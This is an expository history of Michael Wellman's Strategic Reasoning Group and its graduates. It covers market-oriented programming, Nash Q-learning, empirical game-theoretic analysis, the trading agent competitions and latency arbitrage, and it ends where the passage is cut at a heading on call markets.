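# Michael Wellman's Strategic Reasoning Group and the Students It Trained

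## The group's beginnings and its first graduates, 1992 to 2003

Michael Wellman leads the Strategic Reasoning Group, a computer science research group at the University of Michigan. The group studies how agents behave when many of them share an environment. An agent is a program or person that chooses actions in pursuit of its own objective, such as a trading program, a bidder on an auction site or a driver picking a route. How well each one does depends partly on what the others do. *Michael Wellman*, a profile from the university's institute for computational discovery (MICDE), describes the group's aim as understanding and engineering such environments with concepts from both economics and computer science. It names financial markets, information security and sustainable transportation as applications.

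Wellman earned a doctorate at MIT in 1988, then worked on probabilistic reasoning and planning for four years at the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory, according to a biography from IFAAMAS, the foundation that runs the main conference on autonomous agents. He came to Michigan in 1992 and turned to markets as a way of coordinating computer programs. Most of what follows is about seven of the students he trained there.

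| Graduate | Doctorate | After Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Wurman | 1999 | North Carolina State University; Kiva Systems (warehouse robots); Sony AI |
| Junling Hu | 1999 | University of Rochester; data science in industry |
| William Walsh | 2001 | IBM Research; CombineNet (auction software) |
| Daniel Reeves | 2005 | Yahoo Research; Beeminder (goal tracking), as co-founder |
| Yevgeniy Vorobeychik | 2008 | Sandia National Laboratories; Vanderbilt University; Washington University in St. Louis |
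| Elaine Wah | 2016 | IEX, a US stock exchange |
| Xintong Wang | 2021 | Harvard University; Rutgers University |

The group is larger than this. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database of doctoral advisers, lists 20 students in its entry for Michael Paul Wellman and omits at least two others, Wah and Wang.

### The vocabulary

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Two shops that set prices on the same street are playing a game, because each shop's profit depends on both prices. A strategy profile is a choice of one strategy for each player, such as shop A charging $4 and shop B charging $5. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both shops charging $3 is an equilibrium if neither would earn more at another price while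 its rival stays at $3, even if both would earn more by charging $5.

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested behaviour leads to a desired outcome. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, because their own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Reinforcement learning is learning to act by trial and error from numerical rewards, as when a backgammon program plays thousands of games and comes to favour the moves that led to wins.

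### Markets inside the computer

Wellman's first project at Michigan used economics as a programming technique. In market-oriented programming, the designer divides a computing problem among agents that buy and sell, and prices determine how resources are allocated. Suppose two programs share ten hours of processor time, and at a price of p per hour the first demands 24/p hours and the second 16/p. At a price of 2 they demand 20 hours in total, so the price rises. At 5 they demand only 8, so it falls. At 4 demand equals supply, so the first program gets six hours and the second gets four, and no central scheduler needs information about how valuable either job is.

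Wellman described WALRAS, his system for building such economies, in a 1993 paper that received an IFAAMAS award for influential papers in 2012. He tested it on a multicommodity flow problem, in which several cargoes have to cross a shared transport network where traffic raises everyone's costs. When the only agents were shippers, each looking for its own cheapest route, the result was inefficient because no shipper paid for the congestion it caused the others. When Wellman added carriers, agents that sold space on each link at prices that included the congestion, the market reached the efficient allocation. Because the result depended on the market's design, he claimed in the abstract only that building the decision process "according to economic principles" can lead to efficient allocation.

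All this assumes that the agents in WALRAS take prices as given and that none of them misstates its demand to move a price in its favor. That is reasonable when one designer writes every agent, but much less so when the agents belong to different people. By the mid-1990s, the internet had made the second case the interesting one.

### AuctionBot

Wurman's doctoral work dealt with the rules of such markets. He, Wellman and Walsh built the Michigan Internet AuctionBot, a server where anyone could set up an auction. People could bid through web forms, and programs could bid through a programming interface. Auction sites of the time typically offered one or two fixed formats, but Wurman and his colleagues broke the auction down into separate choices that a user could combine into a format.

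The bidding settings controlled how many buyers and sellers could take part, in what quantities, and whether a new bid had to beat the standing one. The clearing settings controlled when the server matched buyers with sellers, which could be at a fixed time, after a period without new bids, or with every new bid. A third group controlled what information bidders received during the auction, such as current prices or past transactions.

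The pricing rule set the price at either the Mth or the (M+1)st highest of all the bids and sellers' asking prices ranked together, where M is the number of units on offer. Suppose one seller asks $10 and three buyers bid $30, $25 and $15. Under the Mth-price rule the winner pays $30, as in an ordinary first-price auction. Under the (M+1)st-price rule the winner pays $25, as in the second-price auction described above. Both rules also work unchanged in markets with many sellers. A researcher could therefore change only this setting and see how bidders responded.

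The group used AuctionBot for teaching and research, and in 2000 it became the platform for the first Trading Agent Competition, in which programs from different universities competed as travel agents, buying flights, hotel rooms and event tickets for clients. ACM SIGAI's *Michael Wellman (2014 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024) credits Wellman with an instrumental role in launching that competition. Wellman also designed configurable auctions for trade between businesses as chief market technologist of TradingDynamics. Wurman went on to work on robots. AuctionBot could run almost any market but had no method for choosing bids, and the competition led the group to work on that problem for years.

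### Nash Q-learning

Junling Hu studied a general form of that problem in a thesis on how an agent should learn to act when the other agents are learning too. The setting is a stochastic game, which is played over many steps, with the players' joint actions setting both the rewards and the next state. These games are also commonly called Markov games, the name used in Hu's summary of the thesis, *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*. The summary adds the difficulty that agents cannot see one another's payoff functions and have to learn about them through play.

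Q-learning was already a standard method for a single agent. It keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s,a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the value of the best action in the next state. Shoham, Powers and Grenager explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003) that this fails in two places once there are other agents. The Q-value ignores what the others did, and "the best action in the next state" is no longer well defined, because an action's value depends on what they do. Michael Littman had solved the zero-sum case in 1994, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each can plan for the worst. Hu and Wellman wanted a method for general-sum games, in which interests may partly coincide.

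Their answer was to make the Q-values depend on everyone's actions and to replace the maximum with an equilibrium:

Q_i(s,a) ← (1−α)Q_i(s,a) + α[r_i + β·NashQ_i(s′)]

Here a is the joint action, one action per agent, and r_i is agent i's reward. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor β sets how much future reward counts. The new term, NashQ_i(s′), is agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at the next state s′, a one-shot game whose payoffs are the agents' current Q-values. To compute it, each agent keeps Q-values for all the agents and updates them from the actions and rewards it observes.

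Suppose two agents reach a state where each can share or grab. By their current Q-values, both get 6 if both share and 2 if both grab, while a lone grabber gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. Grabbing is better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab, and NashQ is 2. If the old estimate for the joint action that led here is 4, the reward is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 3.4. An agent that used the largest number in the table, 8, would get 6.1 because it would be assuming that the other would share while it grabbed.

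The formula can give more than one estimate when the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose instead that two agents get a payoff only if they pick the same route. The left route gives the first agent 5 and the second 3, and the right route reverses those payoffs. Agreeing on either route is an equilibrium. With the other numbers unchanged, the first agent's new estimate is 4.75 if it counts on the left route and 3.85 if it counts on the right, and the formula provides no way to choose between them. Hu and Wellman acknowledged this from the start, writing in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1998) that their algorithm needs to be combined with other learning techniques when a game has several equilibria.

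### The proof and its repair

The 1998 paper also included a proof of convergence, which requires the equilibrium of every stage game to be either a global optimum or a saddle point. At a global optimum, every player gets its highest possible payoff. At a saddle point, each player would do at least as well if the others departed from the equilibrium. The share-or-grab game has a saddle point, since a grabber gains if the other player switches to sharing, but the two-route game has neither kind of equilibrium.

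The proof depended on a lemma that each update brings the Q-values closer to their true equilibrium values. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample. It has an opening state with nothing to decide, followed by a single two-player stage game. The true game has a saddle point worth 1−ε to each player, for some small ε. Errors of at most ε in each cell of the learner's table can turn it into a game with a global optimum worth 1+ε. With ε at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of the opening state is 0.81, but the update sets it to 0.99, so the largest error in the table grows from 0.1 to 0.18.

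Hu and Wellman's proof had not covered the case of a saddle point in the true game and a global optimum in the estimated one. Bowling showed that the lemma holds if the true game and every estimate along the way have a global optimum, or if they all have a saddle point. He still saw little value in the result, because nothing ensures that a table with the right property keeps it after the next update, and the learner cannot check its estimates against a true game it does not know. According to Bowling, the underlying problem is that a small change in Q-values can cause a large change in a state's equilibrium value.

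Hu and Wellman accepted the correction. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states it, the theorem in their journal article requires that either every stage game met during learning has a global optimum or every one has a saddle point, and that the agents always use that kind of equilibrium in their updates. The agents must also try every joint action in every state infinitely often, while the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Later theorists have kept these conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) calls them classical, and *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) adopts the definitions to study how well the method performs with limited data.

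The journal article *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) gives some evidence of how much the conditions matter in practice, using two games on a three-by-three grid. Two agents start in the bottom corners and move one cell at a time. Reaching a goal earns 100 points, and agents who try to enter the same cell bounce back and lose a point each. In the first game, each agent heads for the opposite top corner, and the two can easily avoid each other. In the second, both head for the middle of the top row, and a barrier above each starting cell lets an agent through only half the time. An agent can avoid the barrier by going through the bottom middle cell, but only one can enter that cell at a time, so each agent does best if the other tries the barrier.

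Stage games in both grids violated the theorem's conditions. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, but learning can fail when they are violated, and it did so in the game where the two-route example suggests it would.

The article also compared Nash Q-learning with single-agent Q-learning. Pairs of agents were more likely to find a jointly optimal path with the Nash method, and both agents did better if even one used it. The second finding is the most useful result of the experiments because it gives some evidence of how the method performs against a different kind of learner, but that evidence comes from only two small grids.

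### Why learn an equilibrium at all?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager, then at Stanford, criticized the convergence results more broadly. They called them awkward because Nash Q-learning was meant to handle general-sum games, but the proof covers only games that closely resemble the zero-sum and pure-coordination cases, which were already understood. Littman had made the same point in 2001 with his Friend-or-Foe algorithm. An agent can take the largest entry in its own table if every stage game has a global optimum, or plan for the worst, as in the zero-sum case, if every stage game has a saddle point. Neither approach requires computing an equilibrium, so Nash Q-learning's equilibrium calculation is unnecessary in the games its convergence theorem covers. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) proved convergence for a different method under weaker assumptions, also without computing an equilibrium.

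Outside those cases, the agents must also agree on which equilibrium to use. Shoham and colleagues observed that this requires an oracle to coordinate them, and that with an oracle it is unclear why the agents should need to learn to coordinate.

Their deeper objection was that an equilibrium does not tell an agent what to do. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, make the case with a small game. The row player chooses Up or Down, the column player Left or Right, and the payoffs, row player first, are these:

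| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. A column player who sees Down every time will answer Left, giving payoffs of 2 and 1, the equilibrium of the stage game. But if the row player keeps playing Up, a column player who is paying attention will move to Right, and they get 3 and 2. The row player has taught the column player a response that benefits both. A method that values every state at its stage-game equilibrium does not account for this teaching.

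Their other example is rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose at random with equal odds. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, and so does not win tournaments. They preferred to ask which learning rule earns a high reward against a specified class of opponents, and considered convergence to equilibrium "not a goal in and of itself".

Wellman gave detailed comments on a draft of the 2006 essay, and he and the economist Rakesh Vohra edited the journal issue that published it alongside responses. In one response, *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) took the criticism further, arguing that many learning problems gain nothing from being modeled as games. In simulated robot soccer, for example, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and makes ten decisions a second, and Stone saw little hope of identifying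 any equilibrium of such a game with the methods then available.

Bab and Brafman (2008), however, point out that games with one equilibrium, or with several of equal value, at least give researchers a well-defined target for measuring a learning algorithm. The first grid game is one of these. Shoham and colleagues themselves accept computing equilibria as a legitimate use of learning algorithms, whether or not anyone should play those equilibria. They also acknowledge that approximate equilibria, computed over a restricted set of strategies, had given real guidance in poker and to Walverine, an entrant from Wellman's group in the Trading Agent Competition.

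The concession matters more for the group's later work than for Nash Q-learning. The algorithm held up poorly against the criticism as a procedure for agents to follow in general-sum games, because it does not specify how to choose among equilibria. Restricting the strategies first and then looking for equilibria among those that remain was more workable, and Walsh's dissertation was already moving toward that approach. Hu did not pursue it, and after teaching at the University of Rochester took data-mining posts in industry at Bosch, eBay and Samsung.

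## Solving games by simulation, 2001 to 2010

Walsh's dissertation, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation* (2001), dealt with producers who depend on one another's output and must settle who supplies whom, and at what price. In *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (2003), Walsh and Wellman emphasize that each product breaks down into subtasks for other producers and that producers compete for the same inputs. One way to form a chain is a combinatorial auction, in which agents bid on combinations of goods and the outcome determines whether a chain forms and who joins it. A producer would like to ask for more than its costs, but no chain forms if everyone asks for too much, so each producer's best bid depends on all the other bids.

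In chapter 6 Walsh simulated this game by running auctions between agents that used different bidding rules from a family with adjustable parameters, and estimated what each rule earned in each combination. He used those estimates to identify approximate Nash equilibria among the rules he had tried. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a 2024 survey of the method's first two decades, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald say they know of no earlier published game model estimated by simulating heuristic strategies, meaning hand-designed rules of behaviour. They credit the economists Armantier, Florens and Richard with proposing, in 2000, the idea of a game limited to a chosen set of strategies.

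Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was modeling online economies of software agents. Their 2002 paper studied pricing and bidding games with up to 20 agents and three heuristic strategies, and it was the first to argue explicitly for looking for equilibria in games estimated this way. Walsh's later work at IBM and CombineNet remained closely related to auctions, and he returned to supply chains with Moshe Babaioff. In *Incentive-compatible, budget-balanced, yet highly efficient auctions for supply chain formation*, they designed auctions that sacrifice some efficiency so that a producer's best strategy is to report its true costs.

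The 2002 paper also introduced the heuristic payoff table, which made games of this size manageable. With 20 players and three strategies, there are 3^20 strategy profiles, or about 3.5 billion. In a symmetric game, all players have the same options and payoffs depend only on how many players use each strategy, so the table needs just one row for each way of dividing the players among the strategies. For n players and k strategies, the number of rows is (n+k−1)! / (n!(k−1)!), or 231 here. At one second per simulation, running every profile once would take about 110 years without symmetry and less than four minutes with it.

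At Michigan, Wellman and his students turned the approach into a research program, and in 2006 Wellman named it empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA). "Empirical" referred to simulation, sampling and search, as opposed to the deductive proofs then usual in game theory.

### The procedure

The analyst begins by choosing heuristic strategies. In an example that Wellman and his co-authors use throughout their survey, three bidders compete for three items sold one after another, and the highest bidder in each round pays its own bid. A bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what it has already won, then bids 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of that amount, depending on its strategy.

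Next, a program plays out each strategy profile many times and averages the payoffs. Chance affects every run, here through the values bidders place on the items, so Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of the ten distinct profiles. The averages make up the empirical game, which the analyst can solve like any other. When all three bidders bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone earns 44.2 by bidding 0.5 and 28.9 by bidding 0.7, so bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium of this game.

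The solution is often a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A common way to find one is replicator dynamics, a procedure from evolutionary biology. It starts with some mix of strategies, raises the probability of those that earn more than the average against that mix, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing.

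Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. For player i and profile σ it is

ε_i(σ) = max u_i(s_i′, σ_−i) − u_i(σ_i, σ_−i)

where u_i is player i's payoff, σ_i its own strategy and σ_−i everyone else's, and the maximum runs over all the strategies s_i′ that player i could switch to. The regret of the whole profile is the largest ε_i of any player. At a Nash equilibrium it is zero. The analyst then adds new strategies and measures the regret of the old solution again. If a newcomer does better against it, the game needs solving afresh, and the cycle repeats until no newcomer gains or the computing budget runs out.

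An invented example shows a full cycle. Two traders play a symmetric game with strategies A and B, and later a third strategy, C. The entries give the payoff to a trader using the strategy on the left:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose only A and B are available and the other trader plays A with probability p. Then A earns 10p + 6(1−p) and B earns 12p + 5(1−p). Both earn 7.33 at p = 1/3, and this mix is the symmetric equilibrium. C earns 9 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 7.67 against this mix, so adding C raises the mix's regret from zero to 0.33, and it is no longer an equilibrium. The three-strategy game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which both traders play C, because a trader who switched alone would earn 5 from A or 4 from B. Each trader now earns 6, less than the 7.33 they earned before C was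 available.

### Reeves and infinite games

Real bidders can name any amount, so they have infinitely many strategies. In the dissertation *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, Reeves (2005) wanted a program that could take the rules of a game as input and output strategies for playing it. One chapter solves some infinite games exactly, and most of the rest uses simulation to study games too large to solve exactly.

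The exact method had appeared in 2004 in Reeves and Wellman's *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*. It applies to two-player games in which each player has one private number, such as the value of an item to a bidder, and takes one action, such as a bid. The payoff must be a linear function of those numbers and actions, but the function can change depending on a linear comparison of the actions, such as which bid is higher. These games include first-price and second-price auctions, simple bargaining between a buyer and a seller, and an auction between two roommates who both want the better bedroom.

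A strategy in such a game is a rule that turns a private value into an action. Reeves and Wellman proved that if the opponent's rule is made of straight-line pieces, the best response is too. Within each piece, the expected payoff is a quadratic or simpler function of the player's own action, so the best action is either at the edge of the piece or at a peak that changes linearly with the private value. Their algorithm lists these candidate lines and picks the best one for each range of private values.

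In a simple first-price auction, two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The search for an equilibrium can start with an opponent who bids its full value. Against that opponent, a bid of a wins with probability a and earns a bidder with value t an expected a(t−a), which is highest at a = t/2. If the opponent also bids half its value, a bid of a up to 1/2 wins with probability 2a, and the expected payoff, 2a(t−a), is again highest at t/2. Bidding half one's value is thus a best response to itself, and so an equilibrium. The solver found it in a fraction of a second. GAMBIT, the standard solver for finite games, took 90 minutes on a version with nine possible values and nine possible bids. In its answer, a bidder with value 4 bid 2, but one with value 8 usually bid 3 rather than 4.

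Reeves and Wellman also tried the solver on a problem from Walsh's work, a supply chain with two producers in a row. Each producer asks for a share of what the consumer will pay, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than that. The best strategy then known, which Walsh had helped devise, was not an equilibrium, and the solver computed how to exploit it. Repeated best responses ended in a cycle between two rules, in which one producer insists on a fixed share and the other on the remainder. Together these rules form an equilibrium, but so does any other division of the money. The solver also missed a symmetric equilibrium that Reeves and Wellman worked out by hand. Finding a best response is routine in these games, but repeating the step may not lead to the desired equilibrium.

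For larger games, Reeves had to limit the number of simulations. Symmetry helps less as the number of strategies grows, and 20 players with ten strategies still have about ten million distinct profiles. One remedy was player reduction, which treats 20 traders as, say, four players who each control five. With three strategies, this cuts 231 profiles to 15. But a player who changes strategy now switches five traders at once, which may move a price far more than one trader could. Bryce Wiedenbeck and Wellman corrected this in 2012 with a version in which each player controls a single trader when its own payoff is calculated, while the other players stand for groups.

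Reeves tested these methods on simultaneous auctions and on the Trading Agent Competition's travel game, where they helped tune Walverine, the group's entrant. Bidding based on predicted prices did well in both. In the travel game, the effective predictions were the prices at which supply would equal demand. Wellman's WALRAS had calculated prices of the same kind a decade earlier.

### The supply-chain tournament of 2003

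The competition added a second game in 2003, in which six agents run rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days and are ranked by profit. They buy components from eight suppliers and sell finished PCs to customers whose demand varies unpredictably.

In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues trace that year's ruinous price cutting to the suppliers' pricing rule. A supplier with all its capacity free charged half the base price, and the price rose towards the full base price as orders filled that capacity. Components were therefore never cheaper than on the opening day, day 0. An agent that ordered a year's supply that day got a bargain and raised the price for its rivals, but it also committed itself before it knew what demand would be. When several agents did this and demand turned out low, they had already paid for the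 parts and so had no reason not to cut PC prices. Even so, more and more entrants adopted day-0 ordering during the preliminary rounds.

Michigan's agent, Deep Maize, responded by blocking the rush. It asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, about 170 days of capacity, for delivery by day 30. No supplier could fill such an order, but each reserved its capacity while making an offer, so rivals whose requests came later that day could not get it. Deep Maize then accepted only the part that could arrive by day 30. In the second semifinal, agents in Deep Maize's heat ordered an average of 27,377 units of each component through day-0 requests and made $7.02 million each. Agents in the other heat ordered 70,744 and lost $17.51 million each. Deep Maize finished second in the final.

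The two heats also had different entrants and different demand, so the team built an empirical game to isolate the tactic's effect. Its two strategies were versions of Deep Maize, one that bought aggressively on day 0 and a baseline that treated day 0 like any other day. The team ran at least 30 games for each profile, with and without an agent that blocked the rush.

| | Without blocking | With one blocking agent |
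|---|---|---|
| Probability of aggressive buying in symmetric equilibrium | 0.82 | 0.03 or 0.99 |
| Expected profit per agent in that equilibrium | −$9.59 million | $5.92 million or $7.01 million |
| Most an agent could gain by switching, if all the others used the same mix | $10.6 million | $0.97 million |

Without blocking, each additional aggressive buyer reduced the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million on average, yet most agents still bought aggressively in equilibrium. Self-interested play under those rules would therefore produce the losses seen in the tournament even if the entrants made no mistakes. Blocking made the choice between the other two strategies nearly irrelevant and helped every agent, including those it was meant to thwart. When Estelle and colleagues let agents choose among all three strategies, every pure equilibrium they found had one to three blockers.

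These figures come from variants of a single team's agent, and other designs might have responded differently. RedAgent, which won the tournament, coped well with blocking because it kept buying throughout the game. But the tournament results, which came from an uncontrolled mix of entrants, support the same conclusion. After the team adjusted for demand, blocking raised average profit from a loss of $1.41 million to a gain of $5.20 million.

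The team had to adjust scores for demand because luck with demand dominated them and one game took about an hour. It estimated how profit varied with demand, then averaged over the known distribution of demand, which it had approximated from 200,000 simulated demand histories. Playing that many full games would have taken 22.8 years. According to Wellman and his co-authors, the technique cut the simulation needed by up to half.

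A tournament also ranks agents only against the opponents they met. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) therefore scored each agent by its regret when all the others play an equilibrium, so that beating weak entrants earns no credit. Kiekintveld (2008) notes in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* that game theory had previously played little if any role in analyzing such supply chains.

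### Vorobeychik: learning payoffs and choosing rules

The tournament's designers rewrote the pricing rule for 2004. Vorobeychik, who had worked on Deep Maize, asked whether a smaller change would have been enough. In a 2006 study, he and his colleagues estimated a separate empirical game for each of several storage charges to see how much a higher charge would discourage stockpiling. Agents bought less on day 0 as the charge rose, but no reasonable charge stopped the rush. This was the first study explicitly presented as empirical mechanism design, in which the designer judges each set of rules by simulating how agents would respond to it.

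Vorobeychik extended this work in two directions. One was to estimate payoffs for strategies that nobody had simulated. He and his colleagues were the first to fit a payoff function to simulation data by regression, with strategy profiles as inputs and payoffs as outputs. The simplest form of the idea is to interpolate between simulated payoffs. In the three-bidder auction, when two rivals bid 0.3, a bidder earns 51.5 by bidding 0.3 and 44.2 by bidding 0.5. The midpoint, 47.85, is an estimate of the payoff for bidding 0.4. Simulation gives 50.48. The estimate is more than 2.5 points too low, but it leads to the correct conclusion that switching from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower the bidder's payoff. The payoffs are so close that an overestimate half as large would have reversed that conclusion.

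The other direction was a search over rules. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2012) presents work from Vorobeychik's student years. In its two-stage setup, the designer chooses a mechanism and the participants then play the game it creates. An optimization program proposes a mechanism, measures how well the predicted outcome meets the designer's goal, and uses the result to choose the next proposal. The program needs no formula connecting rules to outcomes. The designer can also impose constraints, such as requiring that no participant expect to lose by taking part. In several two-player settings the search found optimal or nearly optimal rules, and in some cases it improved on the best ones known.

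Both steps depend on finding equilibria in games with infinitely many strategies. In *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games* (2008), Vorobeychik and Wellman described the Reeves-Wellman solver as one of the few tools available for any general class of infinite games. They also developed search methods for cases where only a simulator exists.

### Noise, multiple equilibria and untested strategies

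Averages from a limited number of runs contain errors, and a small error can create an equilibrium that the true game lacks. Vorobeychik and Wellman (2009), in *Strategic analysis with simulation-based games*, review confidence bounds for finite samples and the conditions under which estimated equilibria converge to the true ones. Later researchers made the bounds more precise. If every estimated payoff is within 1 of its true value, regret can be off by at most 2, because it is a difference between two payoffs. Every true equilibrium therefore has an estimated regret of at most 2, and every profile with an estimated regret of 2 or less has a true regret of at most 4. Areyan Viqueira (2021), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, strengthened such guarantees and applied them to mechanism design.

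Guarantees of this kind are conservative. For a two-bidder auction with 20 samples per profile, Wellman and his co-authors could guarantee with 95% confidence only that the estimated payoffs were within about 5.6 of the true ones, which was too loose to be useful. Bootstrapping gave a much tighter estimate. It repeatedly redraws samples at random from the existing data, rebuilds the game and records how the regret varies. For this auction, it put the regret of the estimated equilibrium at 0.24 on average and below 0.72 with 95% confidence, while the true regret was 0.01. The bootstrap offers no firm guarantee, but in tests it has often been well calibrated.

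Several of the Michigan graduates worked on choosing which profiles to simulate. In 2003 Walsh proposed sampling whichever profile would most reduce the expected error in the current solution. Wurman, by then in North Carolina, published a search method with Ashish Sureka in 2005 that moves from profile to profile by following profitable deviations. In 2008 Patrick Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman introduced minimum-regret-first search. It keeps a lower bound on each profile's regret, based on the deviations simulated so far, and always tests another deviation from the profile with the lowest bound. This usually confirms a good approximate equilibrium after simulating a small fraction of the profiles. Finding an exact equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, however, requires evaluating every profile in the worst case.

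None of this determines which equilibrium players will reach when there are several. In the tournament game with a blocking agent, almost everyone buys aggressively in one symmetric equilibrium and almost no one does in the other. Reeves argued that the problem often disappears in practice, because if someone distributes software that plays one equilibrium, users have no reason to modify it unless they expect others to do so. That works for a designer who can supply everyone's software, and it provides the coordinating oracle that Shoham and his colleagues had found missing from Nash Q-learning. It does not help an analyst predict what independent competitors will do, so analysts usually run the solver from many starting points and report every equilibrium it finds.

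Untested strategies are the most serious difficulty. In the three-bidder auction, everyone bids 0.3 in equilibrium, but 0.3 was the lowest fraction included, so the game contains no information about lower bids. Wellman and his co-authors acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of a restricted game to those of the full one, so confidence in the results generally rests on experiments.

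Adding strategies does not steadily improve the analysis either. Jordan, Julian Schvartzman and Wellman showed this in 2010 with a two-player game. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 always yield 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Strategy 4 yields 4, 6 and 8 against those three, respectively, and 4 against itself. An analyst who starts with strategy 1 and adds the others in order finds equilibria whose regret in the full game rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to 0 when strategy 4 is added. An analyst who started with strategy 4 would have reached zero regret immediately.

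Since the order matters so much, the group began to automate the choice of which strategy to add. In 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train a new trading strategy against the current equilibrium, added it to the game, solved the game again and repeated the process. Across several trading games, the trained strategies outperformed the hand-designed ones. Researchers at DeepMind later generalized the procedure, using deep neural networks as the learners, and called it policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

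## High-speed trading, spoofing and pricing algorithms, 2010 to 2026

The Trading Agent Competition's markets were artificial, but by the late 2000s programs also did much of the trading on real exchanges, and their owners spent heavily to make them faster. In 2009 Wellman proposed changing the exchanges' rules to end this race for speed. Members of the group then built simulated stock markets to study how fast and deceptive trading affected other traders.

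### The simulated market

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the best offer to buy is $99 and the best offer to sell is $101. A buyer willing to pay $101 trades immediately, while an offer of $100 joins the list and becomes the new best offer to buy. The gap between the best prices to buy and sell is called the spread, and a narrower spread makes trading cheaper.

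The group's market trades a single security through such a book. The security has a fundamental value, which drifts over time:

r_t = κr̄ + (1−κ)r_{t−1} + u_t

Here r_t is the value at step t, r̄ is its long-run average, κ sets how strongly it returns to that average, and u_t is a random shock. With an average of 100,000 and κ at 0.05, a value of 101,000 falls to 100,950 at the next step without a shock. Traders arrive at random times, and each adds a private value to the fundamental because investors differ in what they own and how urgently they need cash.

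Total surplus measures welfare in this market. If a buyer who values the security at 103 buys from a seller who values it at 98, the trade creates a surplus of 5. The price determines only how the two share it. The simplest traders use a standard strategy called zero intelligence, in which each trader seeks a random profit within a fixed range. A buyer who values the security at 103 and draws a profit of 4 offers 99.

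### Latency arbitrage

Elaine Wah used this market to study latency arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets by reacting faster than other traders. The same US stock trades on several exchanges, and regulations require orders to go to the exchange with the best price. Ordinary traders rely on a public quote that a central processor compiles from all the exchanges, a few milliseconds late. Fast traders get their data directly from each exchange.

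In Wah and Wellman's example, the public quote shows a best buying price of 104 and a best selling price of 110. A seller asking 105 arrives at exchange 1. Nobody will pay that much, so the order waits there, but the public quote hasn't been updated to include it. Then a buyer willing to pay 109 arrives at exchange 2. The outdated quote still shows a best selling price of 110, so this order waits too. An arbitrageur watching both exchanges buys at 105 and sells at 109, making a profit of 4. With an up-to-date quote, the buyer's order would have gone to exchange 1 and traded with the seller directly.

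Wah and Wellman published their two-exchange model in June 2013, and in December Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) attached it to a letter to the US futures regulator. Wah and Wellman simulated the market 200 times for each quote delay, from zero to one second, with and without an infinitely fast arbitrageur. Each run had 250 zero-intelligence traders and lasted 15 simulated seconds.

The arbitrageur reduced total surplus even when its own profit was included. Duffin and Cartlidge reproduced this result in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets* (2019). At long delays, they measured a surplus of about 3.0 million without the arbitrageur and 2.8 million with it. A single combined exchange produced 2.95 million, so splitting the market increased surplus slightly, but only without the arbitrageur.

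The reason is that continuous trading matches a buyer and seller as soon as their prices allow, even if waiting would produce a better match. Suppose a seller who would accept 90 meets a buyer who would pay 95, and they trade for a surplus of 5. A moment later, a buyer who would pay 110 arrives and finds no seller, although a trade between that buyer and the first seller would have created a surplus of 20. Splitting the market sometimes keeps the first pair apart long enough for the better match to happen. The arbitrageur undoes this benefit by buying from the first seller and selling to the first buyer.

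Wah and Wellman slightly overstated their results when they concluded that the arbitrageur brought no compensating benefit. The arbitrageur widened spreads, but it also sped up trades by as much as 30 milliseconds and kept prices closer to the fundamental value.

### Call markets

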